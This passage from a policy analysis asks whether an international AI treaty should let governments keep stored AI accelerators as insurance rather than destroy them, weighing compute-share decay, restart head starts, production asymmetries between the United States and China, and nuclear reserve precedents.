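| 1 | 4.0% | 8.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 4.0% | 10% |

At the current rate of growth, a reserve with a tenth of the world's computing power would have only a thousandth after five years. It would then be almost useless against a rival that had kept buying new accelerators. If production stopped, the reserve would keep its share and might gain a little as the accelerators in use wore out. If 5 percent of those in use failed each year and none failed in storage, the reserve would make up 12.6 percent of the remaining computing power after five years.

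These figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts delivered accelerators, whether or not they are running, and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements make little difference while the stock is growing quickly, but they would matter in a long halt. Rated speed also leaves out memory and networking, which affect how useful an accelerator is.

A world average understates what older accelerators are worth to China. Epoch AI rates Huawei's strongest current model, the Ascend 950, at about half the speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. It expects no Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, a 2024 model, until late 2028. A B200 that China stored today would be about as fast as anything Huawei could make two years from now, though in the United States it would be at least two generations old by then.

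The formula measures whether a party could keep up with a rival, but not whether its store is dangerous. The danger depends on how capable a model the stored accelerators could train, which does not fall as the rest of the world buys more and rises if researchers find better algorithms. At the yearly rate of improvement Scher and colleagues cite, the same accelerators could after three years train a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start. Over the same period, growth of 2.5 times a year would cut their share of the world's computing power to about a sixteenth. Without limits on production and research, the store would therefore become less useful as insurance while becoming more dangerous.

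The MIRI draft would restrict both, so stored accelerators would keep more of their value as insurance. But under those restrictions few other accelerators could be training large models, and restarting the stored ones would be the fastest way to break the agreement.

### What a restart restores

If Russia added a thousand warheads, the United States could load a thousand from its reserve. The two countries would then have equal forces again, and each could still retaliate against the other, without either firing a warhead. Restarted accelerators, by contrast, give their owner an advantage mainly when it uses them to train a more capable model, which gives its rival a reason to train a better one. The parties would be back in the race that the agreement was meant to stop.

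Whether that is worse than falling behind depends on where the danger comes from. Scher and colleagues believe that "any actor building ASI, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone," where ASI means artificial superintelligence. If so, a second project adds another chance of the same disaster without protecting a country from the first, and accelerators stored to rejoin the race are not insurance.

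Someone who expects governments to stay in control of advanced AI would reach the opposite conclusion, because the main danger would then be one government gaining a decisive military or economic advantage. Restarting stored accelerators could prevent this, as loading reserve warheads is supposed to do. The prospect of a restart might also keep a rival from leaving the treaty, since a lead of only a few weeks is hardly worth breaking it for.

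Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. Their draft treaty relies on stopping the violator, and they expect that a credible threat to disable its accelerators would discourage breakout. Against a small state, this fits the treaty's purpose better than restarting stored accelerators would. But stopping China or the United States could mean attacking a nuclear power, and a leader unwilling to do that might restart the stored accelerators instead.

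A government could also restart its stored accelerators to run existing models rather than train larger ones, for example to find weaknesses in its own computer networks before a rival's AI does. That would strengthen its defenses without advancing AI technology. But the government could switch the same accelerators to training, and after a breakdown in relations there might be no inspectors left to confirm that it had not. None of the sources discusses this option in detail.

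### Easier to sign or easier to leave

Among the sources, Scher and colleagues come closest to arguing that stored accelerators make an agreement easier to sign. They say their plan lets accelerators continue to exist to balance "political viability and efficacy." They are mainly concerned with preserving useful AI services, but the same reasoning applies to keeping accelerators as insurance. A government that distrusts its rival will be more willing to switch accelerators off than to destroy them, because it can switch them back on if shutting them down proves to be a mistake.

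The American lead gives this argument some force. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China left an agreement, the United States might keep part of its lead by restarting within three months, but would probably lose it if rebuilding took a year. An American president would struggle to justify that risk to Congress.

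Storage would also reduce the immediate financial loss. At 2025 prices, destroying 100,000 H100s would cost their owners about $3 billion. Scher and colleagues expect that the US government could take accelerators by eminent domain if it compensated the owners. Owners who expected to get their accelerators back in a few years might accept less compensation, although accelerators lose value quickly while new ones are still being produced.

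The opposing argument is that anything that makes it easier to restart after a rival defects also makes it easier to defect. Scher and colleagues accept this risk by allowing accelerators to be kept. Baker describes a related danger in agreements with weak verification: states are less afraid of being caught, less likely to be stopped, and more tempted to defect first because they expect others to do so. He assumes that states recognize the weakness and that each has reason to cheat or to distrust the others. His argument is about inspection, but stored accelerators could have a similar effect. If both sides could restart within weeks, each would have little time to find out whether the other had begun.

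A simple calculation shows when each argument is stronger. Suppose one party starts to break out. The other needs *d* months to notice and decide to respond. The first party needs *r₁* months to get its accelerators running, and the second needs *r₂*. Then:

*head start = d + r₂ − r₁*

If both parties have stored accelerators that take three months to restart, and *d* is one month, the party that restarts first has a one-month head start, and other states have two months to stop it after they notice. If both had destroyed their accelerators and factories and needed ten years to rebuild, the head start would still be one month, but other states would have almost ten years to intervene. For two countries with equal industries, destroying everything gives the same balance as storing everything and is much safer.

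The result changes if the chip factories survive and their capacities are unequal. Without stored accelerators, China would need about 14 months to make the equivalent of 1 million H100s, while American companies could have them in weeks. If the United States broke out first, China would be more than a year behind. Stored accelerators would remove most of that disadvantage. A reserve is therefore most justified under an agreement that leaves unequal chip industries running, but production limits would have to be strict enough that new production did not soon make the reserve insignificant.

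The nuclear record partly supports both sides. The Pentagon accepted deep cuts in deployed warheads while it kept a reserve, but nobody can know whether it would have refused the cuts without one. In Moscow, opponents of START II cited the same reserve as a reason not to ratify the treaty.

Negotiators could reduce the danger and keep some of the insurance by making restarts slow for everyone. The head start depends only on the difference between the two restart times, so raising both from three months to nine would leave it at one month and give other states eight months to act instead of two. One way to slow restarts is to store accelerators apart from their network equipment and power supplies, which the MIRI draft already classes as AI hardware. The delay would hurt the honest party if a rival cheated with hidden accelerators that were already running, because only the honest party would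 have to wait. Slow restarts are therefore riskier in the early years, before inspectors can reliably find secret data centers, which is also when governments would be most likely to want the insurance.
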